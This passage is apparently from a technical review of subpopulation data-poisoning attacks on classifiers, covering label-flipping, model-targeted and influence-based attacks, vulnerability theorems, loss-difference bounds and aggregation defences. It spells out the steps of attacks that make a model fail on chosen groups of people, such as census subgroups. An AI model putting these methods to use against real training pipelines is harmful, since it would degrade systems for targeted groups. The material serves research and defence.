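|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 21% | 50% | 79% |
| 25 | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| The whole subgroup | 0% | tie | 100% |

With one neighbour, the error equals the share of wrong labels. As the number of neighbours grows, the gradual rise in error turns into the sudden jump in the theorems. Neural networks are not nearest-neighbour classifiers, but the gradual losses on CIFAR-10 look more like the upper rows than the last one. Feldman's coupling does not rule this out, because he assumes that all members of a subpopulation share one true label, and after label flipping the subpopulation has two labels in the training data.

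The theorems also assume that the subgroup boundaries are known. A real model has to infer them from the features, and it uses the same parameters for all inputs. If correctly labelled inputs from outside the subgroup look similar to its members, fitting those inputs limits how much the poison can change the model's predictions for the subgroup.

An attacker with more control over training can come much closer to making the model fail completely on one subgroup. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack in which compromised training software changes one cluster's labels during the last two passes over the data. It reports that the model then gives the attacker's labels to almost every input in that cluster, while the rest of the data is unaffected.

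### Subgroups that the model represents as distinct

If a model has to learn the subgroups itself, those it already separates from other inputs should be easier to poison. Jagielski and colleagues report three relevant comparisons, which vary in quality.

ClusterMatch forms subgroups from the model's internal representation, while FeatureMatch forms them from annotations. On UCI Adult, the five worst-hit clusters lost about 5 to 17 points more than the five worst-hit annotated groups, depending on the poisoning ratio. But on UTKFace, the two methods did equally well at a ratio of 0.5, FeatureMatch was slightly ahead at 1, and ClusterMatch led only at 2, by about 14 points.

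Even that lead is partly due to picking the worst subgroups from pools of different sizes. The five worst of 100 clusters will usually show more damage than the five worst of at most 20 annotated groups, even if both kinds of subgroup are equally vulnerable. Comparing typical subgroups would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

FeatureMatch worked on UTKFace even though the model never saw the annotations that defined the subgroups. Jagielski and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to represent demographic traits.

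The second comparison, on CIFAR-10, avoids the problem of unequal numbers by using 100 clusters from each of six representations within the same small image network, from the input features to the last layer. Target damage rose steadily with depth. The five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 18.7 points when the clusters came from the input features and 32.7 when they came from the last layer. Varying the number of clusters between 50 and 400 made little difference.

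Early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as colours and edges, while the last layer contains the features the network uses to tell the classes apart. Two pictures with similar pixels may be far apart in the last layer, and the model can then learn a false label for one without changing its answer for the other. Pictures that are close together in that layer tend to change class together.

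Differences in the mix of classes within clusters may also explain part of the trend. Clusters from the last layer probably consist mostly of one class, because the network has learned to separate classes there. Clusters based on pixels are likely to mix birds, aeroplanes and ships against similar backgrounds. The attacker gives all the poison one label, which may be correct for some members of a mixed cluster, and correctly labelled poison doesn't reduce accuracy on those members, however much is added. Comparing only clusters with the same mix of classes could separate the two explanations.

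In the third comparison, the attacker changed a single training image instead of flipping labels. Influence functions estimate how changing one training example affects a model's loss on other inputs, and Koh and Liang had earlier used them to make a classifier misclassify photographs of a particular dog. Jagielski and colleagues applied their method to sets of 30 dog photographs, ten sets chosen at random and ten formed by ClusterMatch.

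The attack completely succeeded against both the most vulnerable cluster and the most vulnerable random set. Over the five most vulnerable sets of each kind, the average success rate was 60% for clusters and 24% for random sets. If the most vulnerable set of each kind counts as 100%, the other four averaged 50% for clusters and only 5% for random sets. Successful attacks also took fewer steps on clusters (250) than on random sets (380).

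The sets are all the same size and all the pictures show dogs, so neither the number of targets nor a mixture of classes explains the difference. But ten sets of each kind is a small sample, several sets of both kinds resisted the attack, and the rates cover pictures the attacker chose in advance. The result shows that similar inputs are easier to move together, which has to happen for damage to spread through a subgroup, but it doesn't measure how far the damage spreads to unseen members.

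The cross-network experiment on CIFAR-10 also supports this explanation, because damage fell sharply when the attacker formed clusters with a different network from the victim's. Together, these results make it fairly likely that a subgroup is easier to poison when the model represents its members as similar to each other and different from everything else. They don't show how much of the variation in damage between subgroups this explains, because nobody in these experiments measured each subgroup's distinctness and compared it with the damage.

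### Does it matter whether the attributes are explicit?

Gupta and colleagues propose a related explanation for why datasets differ. On subgroups that make up about 3% of the training data, their largest models lost up to 80 points of accuracy in UCI Adult, around 35 in CivilComments, where the model classifies internet comments as toxic or not, and around 25 in CelebA, where it classifies photographs of celebrities by gender.

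One conjecture is that poisoning is easier to confine to a subgroup when the subgroup's attributes are explicit in the input. On Adult, attributes such as gender and education are input features. On CivilComments, a few specific words usually indicate whether a comment concerns, say, Buddhists. On CelebA, the model has to infer age or hair colour from pixels, and if it fails to separate these attributes from the rest of the image, the false labels also affect its predictions for people outside the subgroup.

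This fits the majority argument well, since the theorems assume a learner that knows every input's subgroup. But the three datasets also differ in task, model type and size. A 3% subgroup has about 1,000 training points on Adult, 4,900 on CelebA and 8,100 on CivilComments. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

The FeatureMatch results of Jagielski and colleagues give the conjecture only weak support. Adult has explicit attributes and UTKFace doesn't. Damage to the five worst-hit subgroups was greater on Adult at ratios of 0.5 and 1, but almost the same on both datasets at a ratio of 2. A better test would use Adult alone, training one model with the race and gender columns and another without them, then attacking the same subgroups in both. If the conjecture is right, damage should be lower in the second model, provided that other columns don't reveal the missing attributes.

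### Where well-fitting classifiers disagree

Learning theory offers a more general account that does not require dividing inputs into subgroups. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) ask when a prediction on a given input is guaranteed to be correct even if an attacker has changed up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training data. They assume that the learner chooses from a known set of classifiers, called hypotheses, and that one of these, $h^*$, is correct on all clean data.

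After the attack, $h^*$ can only be wrong on training points that the attacker changed, so it makes errors on at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training points. If all hypotheses with a training error of at most $\eta$ agree on an input, their answer must be correct, because $h^*$ is one of them, and the input is safe. A learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors also classifies such inputs correctly, since its choice is one of the hypotheses that agree.

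The limit is exact. Suppose some hypothesis $h'$ gives the wrong answer on an input and disagrees with $h^*$ on at most a fraction $2\eta$ of the clean training points. The attacker can relabel half of these disputed points to match $h'$. Then $h^*$ and $h'$ fit the training data equally well, and no learner can determine from the data which is correct. This is the same tie as in the majority argument, except that the disputed points need not form a subgroup.

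Every hypothesis that misclassifies the input disagrees with $h^*$ on some number of training points. Let $d$ be the smallest such number. The attacker must change at least $d/2$ points to make the correct answer uncertain. If the learner can assign labels freely to each subgroup, some hypothesis differs from $h^*$ only on the targeted subgroup. For a subgroup of 120 points, $d$ is then 120 and the attacker needs 60 changes, which agrees with the majority argument.

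Now suppose that the learner can only draw a straight line, and that any line that puts the whole subgroup on the wrong side also misclassifies 200 points outside it. Relabelling all 120 points in the subgroup is no longer enough, because a line that follows the false labels makes 200 errors, while the correct line makes only 120. An attacker who instead adds mislabelled members of the subgroup needs more than 320 of them, a poisoning ratio of about 2.7, because the wrong line misclassifies the 120 original members as well as the 200 points outside. At a ratio of 2, this attack cannot flip the whole subgroup, but it may still cause some damage if another line misclassifies part of the subgroup with fewer errors on the clean data.

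A subgroup is harder to attack when a classifier has to get more other training points wrong in order to get the subgroup wrong. This explains how two subgroups of equal size can differ in vulnerability and why an attack may capture only some members. A model that can isolate the subgroup gets almost no other points wrong, and one would expect the same for subgroups that are distinct in its representation. However, the calculation assumes that training minimises the number of errors, while real models minimise a loss that also counts how badly each point is misclassified.

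Balcan and colleagues illustrate the size of the safe region with linear classifiers through the centre of a ball of evenly spread points. With nine features, 1% of the data poisoned and a large enough training set, more than 80% of inputs are safe. That figure is an average over all inputs, so a particular subgroup could still lie entirely outside the safe region. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) builds on a proof by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that learning can still succeed against attacks on chosen inputs if the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. This result does not protect particular subgroups either, because success means low error over the whole distribution, which a model can achieve while misclassifying every member of a very rare subgroup.

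The guarantee covers almost no new inputs when the model is very flexible. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that if two hypotheses fit the training data perfectly but disagree on an input, no prediction on that input can be guaranteed, even without an attack. If the set of hypotheses is rich enough to fit any labels, this happens for practically every new input. They change the definition to count only hypotheses below some limit of complexity, reasoning that a classifier with a needlessly complex boundary is unlikely to be correct.

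One measure of a classifier's complexity at a given input is the distance from that input to the nearest point the classifier labels differently. The farther away the decision boundary is, the simpler the classifier is at that input. Suppose an attacker can add at most $b$ training points. For each possible label, the learner finds the largest ball around the input that contains at most $b$ training points with a different label. It then predicts the label with the largest ball. This prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the true boundary is farther from the input than the radius of the second-largest ball.

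The wrong label gets only a small ball if more than $b$ correctly labelled training points lie close to the input. The correct label gets a large ball if examples of other classes are far away and the attacker can't add enough points to change that. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) reaches a similar count for sets of training examples that suffice to prove a prediction correct. In the worst case, a proof that must withstand $b$ corrupted points needs $b + 1$ copies of each example, so that at least one copy of each is uncorrupted.

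## Are subpopulations close to another class easier to poison?

Closeness to the decision boundary only partly explains how easy a subgroup is to poison. It matters because the boundary has only a short way to move before a nearby input is misclassified. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to single inputs. If an image's predicted class keeps changing during training, the image probably lies near a boundary, and a little poison should be enough to get it misclassified. But when Rose and colleagues attacked thousands of subgroups of linear classifiers, neither accuracy nor loss on the subgroup before the attack was a good predictor of how many poison points the attack would take. That number depended mainly on which other inputs the classifier had to misclassify along with the subgroup. A subgroup mixed in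 with the other class tends to take few poison points, while one that is just as close to the boundary but deep inside its own class can take very many.

All results from this study are in terms of attack difficulty, with 50% error as the goal.

### The artificial datasets

Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 datasets with two features and two classes, so that anyone can plot the data and see what an attack does. Each class is a cloud of points around a centre, stretched in a random direction. Class separation sets the distance between the two centres and takes thirteen values from 0 to 3. Label noise is the share of points whose label is random and takes eleven values from 0 to 1, where the features carry no information about the label.

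Each of the 143 combinations has ten datasets, one per random seed. Every combination uses the same ten seeds, so the 1,430 datasets are probably variations on ten basic layouts and not fully independent.

Rose and colleagues split each dataset into 16 k-means clusters and treated the negative points in each cluster as a subgroup. They excluded the trivially vulnerable subgroups, where the clean model already misclassified at least half the points, which left 12,317 subgroups to attack.

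### How the model-targeted attack works

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data and the training procedure, and can add points with any permitted features and either label. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker looks for a target model. One way is to train classifiers on the clean data plus varying numbers of mislabelled subgroup members. Among the classifiers that make enough errors on the subgroup, the attacker keeps the one with the lowest loss on the clean data.
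2. The attacker trains an intermediate model on the clean data and all poison points chosen so far. In the first round there are none, so this is the clean model.
3. The attacker searches for the point, features and label together, on which the intermediate model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
4. That point joins the training set, and the attacker returns to step 2. The attack ends when the intermediate model misclassifies at least half of the subgroup's test members.

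Suppose that at some location the intermediate model's total is −3 and the target model's total is +1. A poison point there labelled +1 has a hinge loss of 4 under the intermediate model and 0 under the target model. Adding it increases only the intermediate model's loss, so the next round of training moves the model towards the target.

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* proves that this works for convex losses with a suitable penalty on large weights. Write $L(h)$ for the total loss of a model $h$ on the clean training data, $h_c$ for the clean model and $h_t$ for the target model. Define the distance to the target as the largest amount by which the poisoned model's loss exceeds the target's on any single point. Leaving the penalty aside, the attack reaches a distance of at most

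$$\frac{g(T) + L(h_t) - L(h_c)}{\gamma\, T}$$

within $T$ poison points, where $\gamma$ is a constant for the given target and $g(T)$ grows only as fast as the logarithm of $T$. The term $L(h_t) - L(h_c)$ is the model loss difference. The smaller it is, the fewer points the guarantee requires.

This is why an attack with a poor target model needs so many more poisoning points. In the example where the same subgroup needed 87 points with one target and 647 with another, both targets misclassified the entire subgroup, but the second had a higher loss on the clean data. A linear decision boundary can tilt so that it misclassifies the subgroup and little else, or it can shift as a whole and also misclassify a broad strip of correctly labelled points.

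The original paper found the same effect on MNIST 1–7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, where the goal was to raise the overall error. It compared pairs of target models with about the same error but different losses on the clean data. For a target error of 15%, choosing a target model with a 14% lower loss (4,642 instead of 5,428) cut the number of poison points by more than half, from 6,762 to 3,206. This is roughly what the guarantee would lead one to expect, because it depends on how far the target's loss exceeds the clean model's loss, and that excess shrank by more than 14%.

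The model-targeted attack is stronger than random label flipping, but the gap on UCI Adult is modest. With enough poisoning points for the model-targeted attack to cut a support vector machine's accuracy to 0% on three clusters, random label flipping cut it to 31.4%, 2.8% and 15.5%. According to the paper, the gap is small because mislabelled members of a compact subgroup are already well placed to affect that subgroup, and because 53 of Adult's 57 features are binary, which leaves little to gain from optimizing them.

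Rose and colleagues ran the attack in two rounds, using the poisoned model from the first round as the target in the second. The second round produced the smallest poison set for 3,736 of the 12,317 artificial subgroups, so for about 30% of them the first set of target models had not been the best available. On Adult, this happened in only three of 2,736 attacks. The older KKT attack by Koh and colleagues never produced the smallest set.

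### Cheap everywhere, or very uneven

In poorly separated data, nearly every subgroup was easy to attack. Rose and colleagues illustrate one such dataset with four subgroups, the hardest of which took 70 points out of 2,000, or 3.5%. In the well-separated example, the range was about 5% to 36%. Across all the datasets, difficulties were low and similar when the clean model's accuracy was at most 70%, and varied widely when it was higher.

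The reason is clearest in an extreme case. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, the interactive article from 2022, includes a dataset with a label noise of 1. By chance it has 963 positive and 1,037 negative points, and because the features are useless, the clean model predicts "negative" everywhere. If an attacker adds 75 positive points, spread out like the rest of the data, positive becomes the majority label, and the model should then predict "positive" nearly everywhere. So no subgroup in this dataset should require much more than 75 poisoning points, or 3.75% of the training set.

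Such an attack changes the model's prediction for almost every input, which isn't what people usually mean by a subpopulation attack. Attack difficulty doesn't include collateral damage, but there is little of it in this dataset because the clean model was hardly better than random guessing. The finding that subgroups in poorly separated data are vulnerable is therefore true but of limited practical interest when the classifier is this bad. According to the article, the attack could need considerably more poison points if one label were much more common than the other. With 500 positive and 1,500 negative points, it would need about 1,000.

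Position makes some difference even in the noisy dataset, where subgroups near the middle of the data tended to take more poison points to attack than subgroups at the edge. This pattern is much stronger in well-separated data. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* shows an easy attack on a subgroup at the edge of its class and an attack on a subgroup in the middle that took more than 800 points. Rose and colleagues later illustrated two subgroups of similar size, at roughly the same distance from the boundary, where one took half as many poison points as the other even though the clean model classified both perfectly.

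They then compared attack difficulty with four properties of each subgroup: the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, its size as a fraction of the training set, and the model loss difference. To calculate the model loss difference, they used the target model with the lowest clean loss among those with at least 50% error on the subgroup. Only this difference correlated strongly with attack difficulty. The other three properties showed no significant correlation on their own, although some combination of them might be informative.

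### Why the loss difference sets a minimum price

An attack needs more poison points when the loss difference is high. To see why, let $h_p$ be the poisoned model, and let $P(h)$ be the total loss of a model $h$ on the $n$ poison points. For simplicity, we ignore the small penalty on large weights.

1. Training chose $h_p$ because no other model has a lower total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. In particular, the clean model doesn't, so $L(h_p) + P(h_p) \le L(h_c) + P(h_c)$.
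2. Rearranging gives $L(h_p) - L(h_c) \le P(h_c) - P(h_p)$. The poisoned model's extra loss on the clean data cannot exceed what it saves on the poison points.
3. If $s$ is the most that the poisoned model can save on any one permitted point, the total saving is at most $ns$.

It follows that

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{L(h_p) - L(h_c)}{s}$$

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* proves a more general bound. The argument above works for any rival model $h$, not just the clean one, because the poisoned model has to beat them all. For a given target, and again without the penalty terms, the number of poison points must be at least

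$$\max_h \ \frac{L(h_t) - L(h)}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(h; x, y) - \ell(h_t; x, y)\big]}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single point. Setting $h = h_c$ gives back the simple version. The clean model has the largest numerator, but it also tends to differ most from the target, which makes the denominator large too. Suppose the target's clean loss is 100 above the clean model's and the target can save at most 2 per point, so that the simple bound is 50. A rival halfway along might have a clean loss only 60 below the target's, but if the target can save no more than 0.8 per point compared with that rival, the bound rises to 75. In practice the attacker computes the bound for every intermediate model and keeps the highest value.

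For three Adult clusters, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* reports attacks that used 1,866, 2,097 and about 2,163 points. The lower bounds on the number needed were 1,667, 1,831 and 1,863, so no attack could have produced the same models with many fewer points. The bound was much looser for classifiers of dog and fish photographs, at about half the number used. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) later derived a threshold, computed without any training, for how much poison a given target model requires.

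### Two subgroups at the same distance

An artificial dataset illustrates the role of position. It has 500 negative points in five groups of 100, evenly spaced along a horizontal row, and 500 positive points in a parallel row above them. The clean model's boundary runs midway between the rows. The model's total is −1 for every negative point and +1 for every positive point, so all hinge losses are zero. The attacker adds mislabelled copies of the points in one group.

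If the target is the group at the right-hand end, the line can tilt and pass below that group while the other four groups stay at −1 or lower. The loss on the positive points need not increase either, because the model can raise their totals by becoming steeper in the vertical direction. Raising the end group's total from −1 to 0, where its classification is about to change, adds a loss of 1 for each of the group's 100 members, so the loss difference is 100.

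Unlike the other groups, the middle group always has a total equal to the average over all five groups, because a linear model's total changes at a constant rate along the row. Raising the middle group's total from −1 to 0 therefore also raises the average by 1, and the loss on the row increases by at least 500.

Each mislabelled copy has a loss of 2 under the clean model and 1 when its total reaches 0, a reduction of 1. The combined reduction equals the added loss on the clean points at 100 copies for the end group and 500 for the middle group. Moving the total past 0 doesn't change these numbers, since the added loss on the clean points and the reduction on the copies grow in proportion.

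| | End group | Middle group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 100 |
| Distance from the clean boundary | same | same |
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Clean loss | 0 | 0 |
| Loss difference at a total of 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Mislabelled copies needed | just over 100 | just over 500 |
| Poisoning ratio | just over 1 | just over 5 |

The classifier starts to misclassify the end group at a poisoning ratio of about 1, the value expected from the majority argument for a fully locally dependent model. It doesn't misclassify the middle group until the ratio passes 5, because a straight line can't separate the middle of a row from both ends. If training minimised the number of errors instead of the hinge loss, it would misclassify the middle group at just over 300 copies, since any line that misclassifies that group also misclassifies the two groups on one side.

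Clean accuracy, clean loss and size are identical for the two groups, so none of them could be used to predict which group is harder to attack. Rose and colleagues explain their results in essentially the same way. Clean accuracy and clean loss describe where the subgroup lies relative to the current boundary, but not where else the boundary could go.

### Datasets that resist poisoning as a whole

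The same inequality also limits how much an attacker can raise a linear classifier's overall error. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, studied attacks with no particular subgroup in mind. They measured three quantities along the direction in which the clean model's total increases:

- Separability is the distance between the average totals of the two classes.
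- Standard deviation describes how widely the totals spread within each class.
- Constraint size is the difference between the highest and lowest totals that a permitted poison point can have.

A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed the average loss. If the attacker adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of poison points, the error of the poisoned model is at most

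$$\text{average clean loss} + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{constraint size})$$

For example, with an average clean loss of 0.05, a constraint size of 4 and 3% poison, the error cannot exceed 20%. Well-separated classes with little spread reduce the clean loss, and tight limits on the features reduce the constraint size.

Suya and colleagues compared these quantities with the damage that the most effective of several attacks did to support vector machines at 3% poison. MNIST 6–9 and 4–9 are other pairs of handwritten digits, Dogfish contains the photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains emails to classify as spam or legitimate. Datasets with higher ratios in the last two columns should be more robust.

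| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Separability / standard deviation | Separability / constraint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

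The last row tests whether points near the boundary are what make a dataset vulnerable. In slides on the paper, Suya and colleagues interpret a low first ratio as meaning that more points lie near the boundary, where they are easy to misclassify. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary. Removing them brought the clean error down to almost nothing, but the attack did as much damage as before, and both ratios stayed the same. Adult has by far the highest clean error, yet it is among the most robust datasets. Its ratios in the table come only from points that the clean model classifies correctly, because otherwise they would track the final error rather than the increase.

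The paper acknowledges that seven datasets can establish only a correlation. It adds a small experiment on telling trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, with linear classifiers trained on the features of increasingly well-trained networks. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the added error fell, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the added error. This result concerns overall error. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, the clusters that the network represented as distinct suffered most. A representation that separates the classes could therefore protect the dataset as a whole and still leave some subgroups vulnerable.

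Suya and colleagues expect their factors to matter for subpopulation attacks too, along with the subgroup's position relative to the rest of the data. Results on the Adult dataset show why position is needed. Overall error hardly changes at 3% poison, yet attacks on some subgroups succeed with less. Both can be true because misclassifying half of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data adds only about half a percentage point to the overall error.

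### Subgroups in the census data

The version of Adult that Rose and colleagues used has 15,682 training records, with equal numbers of high and low earners. They attacked the 2,736 of its 4,338 low-earner subgroups that weren't trivially vulnerable, and difficulty varied widely here too. Poisoning the subgroup of people who had never married took 1,490 points (9.5% of the training set), while poisoning divorced craft and repair workers took 281 (1.8%), although the clean model classified both subgroups perfectly. The never-married subgroup is much larger, however. Over all 2,736 subgroups, difficulty again correlated strongly with the model loss difference but not with clean accuracy, clean loss or size.

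Because the model loss difference is abstract and doesn't show which kinds of people are at risk, Rose and colleagues proposed a more meaningful property, ambient positivity. For a subgroup such as "low earners who are female clerical workers", it is the share of high earners among all female clerical workers. This is perhaps the most literal measure of how close a subgroup is to another class.

Among selected subgroups that the clean model classified perfectly and that each made up 1% to 2% of the training set, those with higher ambient positivity tended to be easier to poison. The loss difference explains why. If the clean model predicts a low income for everyone with the subgroup's attributes, it misclassifies the high earners among them. A model that predicts a high income for all of them misclassifies the low earners but gets the high earners right, which offsets part of the extra loss.

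Suppose that a subgroup has 200 low earners, that the clean model's total is −1 for everyone with their attributes, and that the target model raises it to +1 without changing anything else. Each low earner then adds 2 to the loss and each high earner takes 2 away:

| Ambient positivity | High earners with the same attributes | Model loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 300 |
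| 0.3 | 86 | 229 |
| 0.4 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 |

But ambient positivity leaves much of the variation in difficulty unexplained. Rose and colleagues also compared subgroups with ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3, again with perfect clean accuracy and similar sizes, and found that difficulty still varied significantly. In the simplified calculation, the loss difference varies by only about a quarter over that range. The rest of the variation must come from factors the calculation omits, mainly the effect on people with other attributes.

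Subgroups with nearly identical descriptions can differ widely in how hard they are to poison. In one pair, both subgroups consist of low-earning women in clerical jobs and differ only in relationship status. The subgroup recorded as "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the one recorded as "unmarried". According to the interactive article, they make up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training set, and the clean model classifies both perfectly. The attacker therefore needs more than five poison points for each member of the first subgroup but fewer than two for each member of the second.

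Rose and colleagues don't explain the difference between this pair, but it may arise because a linear model has a separate weight for each attribute value and none for combinations. The model therefore cannot raise its total for unmarried female clerical workers alone. It has to raise the weight for being unmarried, female or clerical, which also affects everyone else with that attribute, or use another feature that the women in the subgroup share. "Not in family" is much more common in the census data than "unmarried", so changing its weight probably disturbs more correct predictions. Computing the loss difference separately for people inside and outside each subgroup would test this explanation.

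### How strong is the evidence?

The correlation between loss difference and difficulty is partly built into the method, because both depend on the same target models. If the search finds only a poor target model for some subgroup, that model's clean loss is needlessly high, which inflates the loss difference. The attack then uses more poisoning points than necessary to reach that target, which inflates the difficulty. These shared errors would produce a correlation even if the true values had none. They could be sizeable, because Rose and colleagues found that most attacks came close to the lower bound for their target models and concluded that better targets would bring larger improvements than a better attack.

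Linear models allow a more independent test. Finding the linear model with the lowest clean loss that misclassifies every member of a subgroup is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it without any trial poisoning. Researchers could then compare the increase in clean loss over the normally trained model with the difficulty of an attack that uses no target model, such as label flipping. Requiring 100% error would make the result sensitive to outliers, but researchers could leave out the most extreme members.

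The inequality does not depend on any of this. It holds for every poisoned model that training can produce, so a subgroup is certain to require many poison points if every model that misclassifies half of it has a high clean loss and the saving per point is limited. It remains uncertain how well the loss difference ranks subgroups in the middle of the range, where variation in the saving per point also matters.

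A lesser worry is that the artificial subgroups are pooled from datasets of very different quality. In a noisy dataset, both the loss difference and the difficulty are low for almost every subgroup. That alone would create a correlation across datasets, even if the loss difference did not predict difficulty within any single dataset. But the correlation was also strong on Adult, which is a single dataset.

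The evidence against closeness is weaker than it looks because Rose and colleagues left out the trivially vulnerable subgroups, which made up 44% of the artificial subgroups and 37% of those in Adult. Many of these must lie on or across the boundary, so the study removed the subgroups that best fit the intuition before testing it. Including them would have strengthened the correlation between clean accuracy and difficulty, but only because their difficulty is zero by definition. Among the remaining subgroups, clean accuracy could range only from about 50% to 100%, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

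Clean loss is also only a rough measure of distance. The hinge loss is zero for every correctly classified point whose total is at least 1 away from zero, so it is the same for a subgroup just outside that margin and one ten times as far away. The study didn't correlate difficulty with distance itself. The two equally distant subgroups it illustrates show that distance can't be the only factor, but they don't show that distance has no effect.

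All of these results are for linear support vector machines. The measurements are hard to repeat on neural networks because the same poison set can succeed in one training run and fail in the next, so a subgroup no longer has a single attack difficulty. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* tested its attack on a small network that distinguished ones from sevens. Repeated runs of plain label flipping gave very different errors, even with the same amount of poison and the same initial weights. The model-targeted attack worked only when the initial weights were fixed and the network was trained on all the data at once instead of in random batches. On convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, its results remained erratic.

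Rose and colleagues suggest that their conclusions may also apply to neural networks whose internal representation preserves the spatial relationships between points, since the last layer of a network is often a linear classifier. But training also changes a network's representation, and a flexible network can bend its boundary around a subgroup. This is one reason Gupta and colleagues study how a model's complexity affects its vulnerability. In the example with five groups in a row, a curved boundary could enclose only the middle group. The loss difference would then fall from 500 to 100, and the middle group would be no harder to poison than the group at the end.

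## Are small subpopulations easier to poison?

How easy small subgroups are to poison depends on whether one measures the number of poison points or the poisoning ratio. Small subgroups generally take fewer points to poison than large ones. At an equal poisoning ratio, however, Gupta and colleagues found that the smallest subgroups lost almost no accuracy, even with two thirds of their labels wrong. Size also affects whether anyone notices the attack.

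### The case for small subgroups

If a model predicts the majority label in each subgroup, an attacker only needs enough mislabeled points to outnumber the subgroup's clean ones, which are few in a small subgroup. Jagielski and colleagues needed only 126 poison points to reach 74% error on one CIFAR-10 subgroup. On UTKFace, 29 points (0.4% of the training set) raised the error on one subgroup by 50 percentage points.

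*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* makes a similar argument about a fixed budget. Suppose the data fall into $d$ equally common groups and an attacker may change a fraction $\eta$ of all training examples. An attacker who wants only one input misclassified can spend the whole budget on that input's group, corrupting a fraction $\eta d$ of it. With 20 groups, a budget of 1% of the data corrupts 20% of one group. The paper proves that such an attacker can force an extra error of $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so the same budget does more harm when the data consist of more, smaller groups.

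If a learner could infer a group's labels from those of other groups, corrupting that group alone would not be enough. The proof rules this out by drawing each group's label frequencies independently at random. Real subgroups are seldom so unrelated, and this matters a good deal for small ones.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general rule for how much poison an input can tolerate. Take an input $x_0$ whose most likely label is $y_0$. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean training examples with which some learner predicts $y_0$ with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. The conjecture is that with a training set of size $N$, no learner can tolerate more than about

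$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poison points, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, an attacker who can both insert and remove points can make the learner do no better on $x_0$ than a random guess. The rule excludes learners that know the answer in advance: if someone swaps two labels throughout the training data, the learner's predictions must swap too.

Intuitively, learning the task takes $n$ examples. If more than one in $n$ training points is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ points will usually contain at least one poisoned point.

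Wang and colleagues prove the rule for a case they call instance memorisation, where there are $m$ equally common inputs and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. The learner then needs a number of examples proportional to $m$, and the attacker succeeds by deleting every copy of $x_0$, about $N/m$ points. If we replace each input by a subgroup whose members all share one label, this is almost the majority argument again. Suppose there are 100 such subgroups, two possible labels and 10,000 training points. A learner that guesses when it has seen no member of the subgroup is right with probability

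$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.99)^n$$

which reaches 75% at 69 examples and 95% at 230. Dividing 10,000 by these numbers gives a tolerance of about 145 or 43 points, depending on the choice of $\tau$. The subgroup actually has about 100 training points, so the rule gets the order of magnitude right but can't provide an exact budget.

An input can also be hard to learn because two classes are at nearly the same distance from it, and an attacker then needs little poison to get it misclassified, however common its own class is. Wang and colleagues analyse data in which each of $k$ classes forms a round cloud, and the attacker moves the second-nearest class towards $x_0$ until it becomes the nearest. With ten classes, the attacker must change about 6.8% of the training set if the distances from $x_0$ to the two class centres differ by two standard deviations, but only about 0.8% if they differ by 0.2.

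By the same logic, a small subgroup can be quite robust if the learner can infer its label from similar inputs. Suppose the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, but similar inputs with the same label bring the total to 10%. If the learner can generalise among them, it needs only seven examples instead of 69 to reach 75% accuracy, and the estimated tolerance rises from about 145 points to about 1,400. The conjecture therefore predicts that inputs are vulnerable when they are hard to learn, which is often but not always true of small subgroups.

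A tolerance proportional to $N/n$ is also achievable. Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence by Levine and Feizi, splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so inserting or removing one point affects only one part. If a model trained on $n$ examples is usually right, the defence can train $N/n$ models, and the attacker has to change a fixed share of their votes. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write that such schemes had the best guaranteed robustness at the time but that their practical implications were unclear. Each part has to be large to contain enough members of a rare subgroup, so there are few votes to protect that subgroup.

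### Does the conjecture hold up?

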